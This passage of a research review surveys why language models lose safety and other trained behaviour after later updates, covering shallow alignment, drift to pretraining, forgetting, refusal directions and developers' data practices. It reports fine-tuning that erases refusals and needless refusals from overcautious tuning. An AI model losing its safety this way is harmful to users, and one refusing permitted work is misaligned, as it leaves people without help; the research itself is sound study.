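|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School maths | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The limit multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by 2σ(β · Δ), where Δ is the log of the original model's probability for the token minus the log of the updated model's. If the update has doubled a token's probability, the multiplier is 0.4 for the second to fifth tokens, where β is 2, and 0.97 for later tokens, where β is 0.1. Training therefore soon stops changing the probabilities of the opening tokens but continues to change those of later ones.

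Protecting the opening tokens prevented about nine tenths of Llama's loss of safety on the first two tasks. This supports the view that Llama's safety depends mainly on those tokens, because the protection would have done little if it depended mainly on later ones. The protection barely reduced summary quality but lowered maths accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

Gemma's result is harder to explain. Its refusals began as uniformly as Llama's, and its safety training was also concentrated in the first few tokens, yet ordinary training barely affected it. Shallow safety training may make a model easier to damage, but it doesn't mean every update will damage it.

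Later work suggests that the shallowness comes from the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. A measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 averaged 3.3 across three models with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Qi and colleagues deepened Llama's safety by training it on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. The resulting model lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless tasks.

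A model may also recognise harm well into its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal signals of harmfulness become clearer further into a harmful answer, if researchers read them at the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) acknowledges that refusal appears localised in some models but cautions that this does not mean safety as a whole is an added filter.

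The account also fits some behaviours better than others. A reply about painkillers might open with "The usual limit for adults is" whether the next word is the right number or a dangerous one, so protecting the reply's first five words would not prevent a dangerous number.

### Drift back towards the pretrained model

Pretraining uses far more data than safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this imbalance makes a model revert towards its pretrained behaviour whenever further training disturbs the model. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

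Their theorem treats a language model as a way of compressing data, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. The model fits a large pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set and a still smaller new set. As the new set grows, the fit to both older sets gets worse, at rates related as follows:

rate of loss on alignment data ≈ k · rate of loss on pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. The proof assumes that the model fits all three sets together and that response frequencies follow a power law. It therefore describes dilution of old feedback better than it describes an update that leaves the feedback out.

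This account differs from others in the direction of change it predicts. Without the old feedback, the painkiller model should move back towards its original 20% of unsafe replies, quickly at first and more slowly as it gets close. The account would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if updates mostly caused faults that the pretrained model never had, or if neutral updates usually left safety unchanged. Gemma's small losses on ordinary tasks also fit the account poorly.

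Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two small pretrained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models, at sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining data. More of the same feedback may therefore not make its effect last longer. However, the second stage trained the models on the opposite behaviour, so it didn't test what happens when the old feedback stops.

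Another of their experiments compared training a model towards its own earlier responses with training it towards its later ones. Training towards the earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. However, the target texts differed, and the earlier responses may just have been easier to predict.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied a situation closer to dropped feedback. They trained pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe replies and then, in one set of runs, on the everyday instructions in Alpaca. Safety fell, although the new data was unrelated to it. It fell faster in models trained on safe replies that followed a fixed template than in models trained on varied ones, even when both started equally safe.

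Their theory gives a reason. In its simplest form, which treats each reply as a single token and ignores similarities between replies, the pull on a model that gives safe replies with probability p is

pull = −p · Σ sᵢ² + (1 − p) · Σ uⱼ²

where sᵢ is the share of each wording among the safe replies and uⱼ its share among the unsafe ones. A negative value means a pull away from safety. Suppose p is 0.95 and the unsafe replies are so varied that their term is negligible. With one fixed refusal, the pull is −0.95. With ten equally common refusals it is −0.095, a tenth as strong. Huang and colleagues did not measure these forces in the models themselves, but the order in which the models lost safety fits the formula. For a developer who expects to drop feedback later, the variety of the original replies may matter as much as their number.

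The pull towards earlier behaviour also works against bad behaviour. When Huang and colleagues trained models to misbehave and then trained them on ordinary good answers, the misbehaviour disappeared within a few steps. Models seem to move back towards how they behaved before the latest training, which is less safe if they had only been pretrained.

### Forgetting as a loss of access

A model can also stop showing something it learned while keeping nearly all of it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from almost 100% to about 10%.

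To find out whether the old facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the questions left out of the retraining returned to 96%, even at the end of the second task. The retraining could not have taught the model those answers, so the model must have kept them. It had lost the ability to apply them to that kind of question, which they call task alignment.

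The result was similar for safety. After a deliberate attack had cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score from 100% to 0%, ten training passes over ten refusal examples brought it back to about 99%. The score doesn't measure whether the model also refuses harmless requests.

This account predicts that if a developer drops old feedback, the model will suddenly lose the effect of that training early in the update, but a little new feedback will restore it. The painkiller model might start naming larger doses within a few hundred steps, yet a few dozen new feedback pairs could restore its caution, even on questions they don't cover. If restoring that caution took about as many pairs as the first time, or worked only on the questions in the new pairs, the model would really have lost what it had learned.

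Preventing forgetting is still useful even when it is easy to repair. In the biography experiment, accuracy on the old questions ended at 11% without protection. Freezing the model's lowest layers raised it to 44%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Replaying 50% raised it only to 81%, so most of the benefit came from the first 20%.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that training on new facts affects old facts in two ways. It first shifts the internal representations of all the old facts in a common direction, which hides them without changing how they relate to each other. More slowly, it also alters each old fact separately, and that damage lasts. When the researchers subtracted the common shift in a small model, the sudden loss of old facts disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

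Sometimes the common shift reverses by itself. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on invented people with randomly assigned employers and home towns. The model's recall of old facts collapsed, then recovered as it learned the new ones, without seeing the old facts again. Recall didn't recover when the new facts were about real products, apparently because a product's type hints at its maker, so the shift stayed useful. Most updates to a chat model teach such patterns, so developers can't count on lost behaviour returning by itself. The study tested factual recall in one small model, and preferences may behave differently.

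Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a similar split between fast and slow loss in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in six ways, then continued training on text that used only three of them. Nothing in the new data penalised the other three. The model soon stopped producing them almost entirely, but it could still interpret them when they appeared in its input. It lost that ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

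Tripling the learning rate made the model stop using the missing forms about three times sooner, but lose its understanding of them about nine times sooner. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of understanding to random noise that accumulates in the weights. A strong enough pull towards the original weights prevented this loss.

The same order of events occurred in a model trained on English and French. When training continued on English alone, the model stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, and its internal representation of French deteriorated only later. In code models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the two stages were distinct only in some cases.

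New data can weaken a behaviour without opposing it, as in the experiments with preference pairs. But a model may still be able to produce a behaviour long after safety training has suppressed it. If that ability eventually fades, this may be due more to the amount of later training than to the feedback against the behaviour.

### Whether refusal depends on one internal direction

Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, in tests on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. If that holds generally, an update that disturbs this direction could weaken refusals on every subject at once. Restoring the direction with examples about one subject might also help restore refusals on the others.

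Several later studies dispute that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and some were almost at right angles.

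Yet when the researchers pushed a model's activations along these directions, each one produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Their explanation is that all the kinds of refusal share a core, while features specific to each kind shape how the model refuses. That could reconcile much of the evidence, because a single direction might capture the core and miss the rest. It would also fit Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's result that Llama's refusals after replay mostly survived the removal of one extracted direction.

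If an update drops feedback on one subject, a shared core means that feedback on other subjects may preserve the model's refusals on that subject. The subject-specific features could still change, so good results on requests about weapons don't guarantee good results on medicine.

Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found different directions for the two, and that models could still register a request as harmful while complying with it. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still have much of what the old feedback taught it about which requests are dangerous. That is the kind of loss of access Zheng and colleagues describe, but Zhao and colleagues' finding doesn't show how often updates cause it.

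### The relearning test

If a lost behaviour returns after far fewer examples than it first took, the model must have retained something. Psychologists have used this idea since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory research in 1885, and they call the difference savings:

savings = 1 − (examples needed to relearn / examples needed the first time)

Suppose the painkiller lesson originally took 3,000 pairs and 150 new ones restore it after an update, a savings of 95%. The updated model may also have become better at learning about medicine, so the comparison should include a similar model that was never trained on the original pairs. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that studies differ on this point, and some compare a learner only with its own earlier progress.

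Ten refusals were enough to restore Llama-2-7B-Chat, although safety training often uses more than 100,000 examples. The repair may have drawn partly on pretraining, because the pretrained Llama gave mostly safe replies when its answers began with an apology. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, fifty random safety examples did far less for a model that had probably had no chat training. But they mixed those examples with ordinary training data, whereas Zheng and colleagues trained repeatedly on ten refusals and nothing else, which is a much stronger intervention.

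Huang and colleagues ran a better-controlled version. They taught models a behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed it until it measured near its original level, and then taught it again. Models that had first been taught for longer relearned the behaviour faster, although all of them started the final stage with similar scores. This held for safe replies and for positive or negative film reviews.

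The original training text also left a trace. In Gemma-2-2B, the model's average probability for each token of the safe replies was about 25% before any training on them. After the reversal, it was about 32% in models that had trained on the replies for 128 steps and 35% in those that had trained for 1,024. The reversal stage used similar material, which may account for part of the rise from 25%, but this less easily explains why the probability was higher after longer original training. Simple drift back toward the pretrained model doesn't explain that difference, so it is at most part of the explanation. All of this training was supervised, and training on preference pairs might leave weaker or stronger traces.

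Slow relearning is less informative than fast relearning, because a behaviour can be slow to return even when the model still represents it. In the artificial language, Luo and colleagues found that models relearned the more complex forms much faster than a new model learned them, until they lost most of this advantage with the late loss of representations. The simplest forms took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because training first had to undo their suppression. This result came from a single run.

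Huang and colleagues applied the same test to unsafe behaviour. They trained models to misbehave, corrected them with good answers, and then exposed them to the bad examples again. The misbehaviour returned within a few training steps, and it returned faster in models that had received more of the original bad training. All the models had looked normal before the relapse, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed this difference.

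This theory doesn't cover habits learned in pretraining, which is where a released chat model usually learned its unsafe ones. But Ji and colleagues also saw a few hundred unsafe examples undo much larger amounts of safety training. So if users' clicks start to reward definite answers about painkillers, a small number of clicks may be enough to make the model recommend the larger doses again.

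## Experiments on the alignment tax and on which training methods forget most

Alignment training updates an earlier model, so it can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining, just as a later update can overwrite what it learned from human feedback. Researchers call the loss of other abilities during alignment training the alignment tax. Their attempts to reduce it show the trade-offs of preserving earlier learning and which kinds of training disturb that learning least.

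### How InstructGPT kept its older abilities

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT. They trained it on answers written by people, then used PPO to optimise it against a reward model. Labellers much preferred the result, but its scores on several public language tests fell. To limit the damage, the team mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning and maximised

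average over customers' prompts of [ r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) ] + γ · average over pretraining text of [ log π(x) ]

Here π_SFT is the model after training on the written answers. The first part is the usual reward with a KL penalty. The second part grows when the model gives a higher probability to passages from GPT-3's pretraining data, so it is a form of replay. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining passages for every response the model wrote, which doubled the training time. With four passages per response, the model's fit to pretraining text often got worse during training.

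The table shows scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with reasoning (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

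The pretraining text recovered most of the loss on these tests. It helped less on DROP when the prompts had no worked examples, where the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty as an alternative, testing it on the smallest model with GPT-3 as the reference. Even at a hundred times the normal strength, the penalty did not fully restore the scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. The penalty applied only to customers' prompts, so it left the model's behaviour on other text largely unconstrained.

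Replaying pretraining text during reinforcement learning made answers less truthful than reinforcement learning alone on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This held across three model sizes and three prompt formats. The smallest GPT-3 model answered truthfully 31% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone raised that to 55%, but adding pretraining text brought it back down to 30%. The largest model kept more of its gain, with figures of 28%, 76% and 71%, though its drop from adding pretraining text ranged from 4 to 33 percentage points depending on the prompt format.

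A model can score well on truthfulness by declining to answer, which explains some of this. But the share of answers that were both truthful and informative also fell in seven of the nine comparisons. Labellers' overall preferences hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only those would have missed the loss.

This is a fairly direct example of older data bringing back behaviour that newer feedback had reduced. The replayed text included misconceptions from the web as well as French. The example isn't evidence about refusals, though, because Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training and let InstructGPT comply with harmful requests.

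### Replay, penalties and averaged weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared a wider range of remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model with public pretraining data. They taught it to follow instructions, then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In their main method, the model generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model chooses the best one, and the model trains on the chosen responses before the next round.

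As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined too. Stopping training early would therefore have preserved more of these abilities, but the model would have learned less from the feedback.

The other remedies involved much the same trade. Lin and colleagues tried penalties on weight changes, LoRA, and a penalty for departing from the earlier model's output probabilities. In separate runs with PPO, they tried a KL penalty. The best compromise nearly always came from a simpler method, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

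averaged weights = (1 − α) · weights before + α · weights after

The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, once training is over, and can test many values without training again.

The researchers attribute this to the two models relying on partly different features of the text. An averaged model can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together. Averaging should help most where the two tasks need similar features, as they probably do in a network's early layers. Averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers improved both the reward and the language scores.

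Lin and colleagues then chose a separate α for each of three blocks of layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against a GPT-4 baseline from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. The gains were small, and they acknowledge that the method did not eliminate the alignment tax.

Replaying pretraining data did worse than averaging on two of the three kinds of test, even when the researchers replayed four times as much of it as they had RLHF data. They suspect the sample was too small to represent the pretraining data, since it covered only about 0.01% of it. The result is therefore weak evidence against replaying old feedback, because a developer with 100,000 preference pairs can replay all of them. In the experiments on preference tasks, replaying even a small stored sample worked quite well.

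Averaging might still suit a developer who has deleted the old pairs, because it needs only the old weights. If an update made a model careless about painkiller doses, averaging it with the previous release might restore some of the caution, though it would also bring back some of the faults the update had fixed. Lin and colleagues did not test this. They averaged with a model from before RLHF, which pulls the model back towards behaviour the feedback was meant to change, and measured reward, not how often the model complied with harmful requests.

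The company Zhipu AI used a form of replay when training its Chinese chat service, ChatGLM. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training, which used models of 6 and 32 billion parameters. During RLHF, the developers added an ordinary next-token loss on examples from the earlier supervised stage, and the paper lists this among its practical lessons as a way to reduce shifts in the model's capabilities. They also used a KL penalty towards the supervised model, which was evidently not enough on its own. Supervised examples are far fewer than pretraining passages and usually show the behaviour a developer wants, so replaying them is less likely to bring back unwanted behaviour learned from web text.

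Lambert describes InstructGPT's pretraining term and similar additions as mostly scaffolding, which developers add to stabilise one set-up and often remove in the next generation of models. A later update can therefore lose a safeguard even if developers keep all the old feedback.

### Why training on a model's own answers may forget less

The training method may matter as much as these additions. *RL's Razor*, by a team at MIT, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The team trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, separately on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They then tested it on six older benchmarks, including general knowledge, coding and TruthfulQA. For a fair comparison, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task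 and keeping older abilities.

With reinforcement learning, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed as the model got better at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores but lost much more of the older ability, most clearly in maths. The supervised chemistry runs showed the same trade-off when repeated with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not prevent the loss.

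The team's explanation concerns which of many good answers the model learns to give. Suppose a model states the correct painkiller limit in a sentence 60% of the time, states it in a table 20% of the time, and gives a dose above the limit the other 20%. If every answer within the limit earns the same reward, the closest policy to the original that never exceeds the limit uses a sentence 75% of the time and a table 25%. Its KL divergence from the original model is log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. If the supervised examples always use a table, the model has to learn to use one every time, which gives a divergence of log(1/0.2), or about 1.6. That is about seven times as large, though both policies are equally safe on this question.

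The team proved that policy-gradient reinforcement learning converges to the closest successful policy in a simplified setting where each answer is either right or wrong. Real networks don't meet all the conditions of the proof, so the team also tested the explanation by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. Two methods learned from the model's own answers and two from answers written by other models. In each pair, one method used both right and wrong answers and the other used only right ones. The methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

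One of the methods that forgot more was SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares good and bad responses. Training on stored preference pairs may therefore disturb old behaviour more than training on fresh, scored responses from the current model.

Lin and colleagues' results complicate this, because their main method also trained on the model's own responses yet had a clear alignment tax. They found that DPO reduced the model's abilities less than the other RLHF methods did. A possible reason is that a small change is often enough to make a maths answer correct, whereas a reward model's score can keep rising as the model's style moves further from the original. How far the policy moves may matter more than which method is used.

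*RL's Razor* supports that reading. In a toy experiment with images of digits and clothes, supervised training on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The R² of 0.96 between forgetting and KL that Lambert cites also comes from this toy experiment. In the language models, the relationship was weaker but still strong, with an R² of 0.71.

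Lambert cites a more extreme example from Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to navigate using absolute directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

### Five new tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests understated forgetting. Pretraining data may have included older test material, which would make the corresponding skills easier to keep. Their benchmark, MRCL, uses five image-and-text tasks released in 2025 on which the original models did poorly: medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts.

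They trained Qwen3-VL, a family of Alibaba models that accept images, on the five tasks in turn. The table gives average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter version. GRPO and GSPO are common reinforcement learning methods, and CPO (continual policy optimisation) is the team's own. The last column covers 11 other benchmarks, on which the original model averaged 59.5%.

| Training method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Other benchmarks |
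|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning clearly caused forgetting. GRPO lost an average of 10.9 points and GSPO 14.1. These averages include the fifth task, which the models had no time to forget, and the average loss on the other four was a quarter larger. But supervised fine-tuning lost 22.5 points, and it lost the most at all three model sizes that Luo and colleagues tested.

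The studies therefore agree about which method causes more forgetting, but disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes little enough to ignore. The MIT team measured the effect of one new task in a text model, while Luo and colleagues trained on five unfamiliar tasks in a row. Learning those five tasks probably required larger changes to the policy, which should cause more forgetting according to the MIT team's explanation. The second experiment is closer to the situation of a developer who releases many updates.

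*RL's Razor* treats KL on the new task as a practical predictor of forgetting. Luo and colleagues instead prove a bound on forgetting based on KL on the old tasks, much like the one in *TMS*, and argue that KL on new data is a good substitute only when the old and new tasks are similar.

Luo and colleagues go further and say that GRPO's usual KL penalty fails to reduce forgetting, but their own figures show less forgetting with it. The 4-billion-parameter model lost an average of 6.5 points with the penalty and 10.9 without it, and the 2-billion one lost 6.5 and 11.6. With the penalty, though, the smaller model also learned less to begin with, so its final accuracy was lower than without it. They also suggest that *RL's Razor* partly credits the KL penalty for reinforcement learning's advantage, but that paper's language-model experiments didn't use one.

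Lambert reports a similar trade-off from training a model to use a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe left it out. GLM-5's developers removed their KL penalty to speed up improvement. Developers can thus have a good reason to drop a safeguard even when it is partly effective.

### Protecting old learning without old data

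CPO tries to preserve earlier tasks without storing any of their data. After each task, it finds the weights that moved furthest and adds them to a protected set. During the next task, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ / number of protected weights) · sum over protected weights of |new value − value after the previous task|

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. The method protects the weights that moved most because they probably have a strong influence on what the model learned. Luo and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions, but the link is noisy, so they also tested protecting a random set of weights of the same size. That gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, almost the same as GSPO's 55.9%, while protecting the weights that had moved most gave 67.3%.

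The form of the penalty also affected final accuracy, which was 57.4% with a squared penalty. Squaring barely penalises very small changes, so many protected weights can drift a little, and together those changes can damage an earlier skill.

CPO worked less well in the smallest model, where average accuracy fell by 11.5 points. This was about as much as with GRPO, although accuracy started and finished higher with CPO.

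CPO is attractive to a developer who must delete old feedback because it needs only the previous weights and a list of which ones to protect. The list doesn't record which lessons are still correct, so the method could preserve an outdated dose limit as well as useful caution. It also doesn't help a developer who retrains from the base model. The MRCL tasks reward correct answers, so they don't show whether CPO would preserve refusals.

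### From lost ability to lost safety

Some of this should carry over to trained-out behaviour. If a model names a larger painkiller dose once in a thousand replies, a batch of 64 of its own replies to that question has only about a 6% chance of including one. Reinforcement learning then has few opportunities to reward the unsafe reply directly. Supervised examples from another source can contain blunt, confident answers that the current model would almost never write, and training on them can immediately push the model towards such answers. The protection from reinforcement learning is limited, because users may reward the rare unsafe reply when it does appear, and training on other replies can still cause damage through shared weights.

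The analogy fails if a developer treats general ability as a measure of safety. In the replay experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, Mistral's coding score barely changed while its over-refusal rate varied widely. MRCL gives a milder example, from a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.2% before training, 84.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 80.8% after GSPO. Supervised fine-tuning therefore did better than GSPO on this test, even though it lost the most ability overall. In the 8-billion-parameter model, every method improved the score.

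The alignment tax also gives developers a reason not to keep every old pair. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, ability fell as training on human preferences went on, so a larger store of feedback could reduce ability further if it leads to longer or stronger training. But the loss depends on how far training moves the model, which has no obvious connection to the age of a pair. Replacing 3,000 old painkiller pairs with 3,000 new ones on restaurant recommendations would do little or nothing to reduce the tax. A developer who needs to reduce it would do better to remove some of the repetitive pairs on common subjects and keep those that cover a hazard found nowhere else in the data.

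## What developers report about keeping, reusing and deleting feedback

Several companies have described what they did with old feedback while training successive versions of a real model. They rarely trained the same version with and without it, so their accounts mostly show what developers choose to do. In two cases, though, the developers noticed and fixed an effect of leaving something out of training.

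### Old pairs in the reward model

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic kept all their comparisons and retrained their models on old and new data roughly every week. RLHF tends to make a model's responses less varied, so they collected comparisons using models from several rounds at once.

They also tested what happens to a reward model when one kind of feedback becomes scarce. They held the total at about 42,000 comparisons and varied the mix of helpfulness and red-teaming data in steps of 10%. In the larger reward models, average accuracy changed steeply with the mix where one kind was missing or nearly missing, and much less elsewhere. In another test, they raised the weight on the red-teaming loss from 1 to 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

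In a large reward model, diluting one kind of feedback may therefore do much less damage than deleting it. But these were two very broad kinds of feedback, and a 10% share was still about 4,200 comparisons, so the result doesn't show that a handful of painkiller pairs would work as well as 3,000.

Meta also accumulated its comparisons. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 weekly batches of comparisons, totalling about 1.4 million. Meta trained its safety reward model on all of its own safety comparisons and on Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data. The team had first used other organisations' data because they had little of their own. They kept it because they saw no harm from it and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit. They still collected new comparisons before training each version, since a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on responses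 unlike those it was trained on.

The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, so the first four made up only 6% of the final total. An age limit that removed those four would have deleted little data, but that data differed from the later batches. Annotators started with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones. As the models improved, annotators also found the two responses harder to tell apart, and the share of pairs with a clear winner dropped.

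Pairs in which one response is clearly better are much easier to learn from. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model agreed with annotators 94.3% of the time when they rated one response significantly better, but 55.3% of the time when they were unsure or saw a negligible difference. Only 18% of safety comparisons paired a safe response with an unsafe one. If unsafe responses became rarer as the models improved, these pairs would have been more common in the older batches.

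### Newer pairs in the policy

In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3's reward model over six rounds, each time on all the preference data then available, except pairs with similar responses. For DPO, however, it mainly used the latest batches, which were collected using the best models from the previous rounds.

A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, so it benefits from seeing many kinds of good and bad responses. DPO instead directly changes the policy's probabilities for the two responses in a pair. For example, an old pair might compare two clumsy replies about painkillers, each of which the current policy would write once in a million attempts. DPO could make the better one ten times as likely without users noticing, unless the change also carried over to other wordings. A pair from a recent model is more likely to compare replies that users get.

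Old pairs that Meta left out of DPO could still affect the model through the reward model, which was trained on every pair. Before DPO in each round, Meta fine-tuned the model on example responses, many of which the reward model had picked from 10 to 30 candidates. A pair from the first round could therefore influence the sixth by changing which response the reward model picked. Keeping every pair for the reward model also fits the controlled comparison by Wolf and colleagues, in which combining all rounds gave the best results.

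### How Llama 2 got worse at rhyming

Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions of Llama 2's chat model with RLHF. For the first three, they used only rejection sampling, in which the model trains on whichever of several answers the reward model scores highest.

The third version, RLHF-V3, learned only from answers written by RLHF-V2. It was better overall, but the developers noticed from reading its output that it struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier ones, including those used for V1 and V2. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

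They describe the loss as forgetting, but the choice of data may have caused it. In a passage about sampling settings, they mention that every new RLHF version started from the base model. If so, V3 never had V2's weights, and training could not have overwritten a skill stored in them. Any ability V3 had to rhyme would have come from pretraining and the examples it received.

A skill can fade through such copying even if each version imitates the last one well. Suppose V1's best answers rhyme properly on 90% of poetry prompts, and V2's on only 70%, because V2 improved at something else. The next version has no better examples of rhyming to learn from than V2's unless its training data also includes V1's answers.

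Meta had dropped earlier models' answers, not people's comparisons. The reward model could still have scored a good rhyme highly, but it could rank only the answers it was given. Similarly, if every candidate reply to a question about painkillers is evasive, the reward model will give the best evasion the highest score, however many old pairs trained it to favour a clear statement of the limit. Keeping the comparisons doesn't help much if nothing in the new training set shows the behaviour they favour.

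This case is at most suggestive evidence that dropping old feedback brings back trained-out behaviour. Losing the ability to rhyme is different from regaining a behaviour that earlier feedback had trained out. The later versions also had newer reward models and more data, so the old answers may not fully explain the recovery.

### Replacing user chats but keeping safety data

A later Meta team replaced some kinds of data with each version and kept others. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, starting in January 2024. Fine-tuning begins from Llama 3.1 70B. For each update, the team rebuilds its set of example responses from the latest user traffic, then mixes these with internal safety data, fixes for known faults and data from Llama 3.1's post-training.

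Before using the chats, the team filters them for privacy and safety. This probably removes many of the conversations in which the model behaved worst, so the model has to learn how to handle them from the separate safety data. Under this design, examples of good conversation expire quickly but the safety examples can be kept, whereas an age limit on all the data would remove both.

Nie and colleagues also ran one of the few tests that vary the age of training data. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a test on users, the copy trained on the latest model's traffic did better by 10.6% on depth of engagement (how much people used it, among those who used it at all) and by 1.6% on breadth (how regularly people used it).

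That is good evidence for using fresh prompts, at least if the goal is engagement. It is weaker evidence about old feedback, because the test varied only the age of the prompts, not the reward signal. People might also use a flattering model more, so higher engagement doesn't rule out a return of old faults.

One fault became more common again for a while during development. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 17.9% in the fourth, rose to 22.2% in the fifth, and then fell to 5.8% by the eighth. Needless refusals also peaked in the fifth and sixth versions, at over 30% on internal prompts. Nie and colleagues associate such peaks with overcautious safety tuning. Because a needless refusal can break a character's instructions, new safety training, rather than the loss of old feedback, may explain part of the fifth version's setback.

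### Restarting and continuing in 2026

Developers still disagree about whether to build on the previous version's weights. In *Qwen-CUA*, the Qwen Team and Xlang Lab (2026) describe an agent that operates a computer from screenshots, using the mouse and keyboard. They trained it over several rounds but started every round of supervised training from the same intermediate checkpoint. They wanted carefully chosen data to carry improvements from one round to the next, without what they call "inherited optimization drift".

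Before each round, the team looked for tasks on which the current model failed. Stronger or updated teacher models produced new demonstrations for these tasks, and people recorded more examples of realistic work. For the reinforcement learning that followed, the team ran eight attempts at each candidate task and kept only tasks with at least one success and one failure.

This rule removes training tasks based on results rather than age. A task drops out when the model completes it in all eight attempts, but it can return in the next round if the team keeps it as a candidate and the new model fails it. Eight attempts often miss rare failures, though. A model that fails a task 2% of the time has an 85% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so the task would usually drop out with the fault still there.

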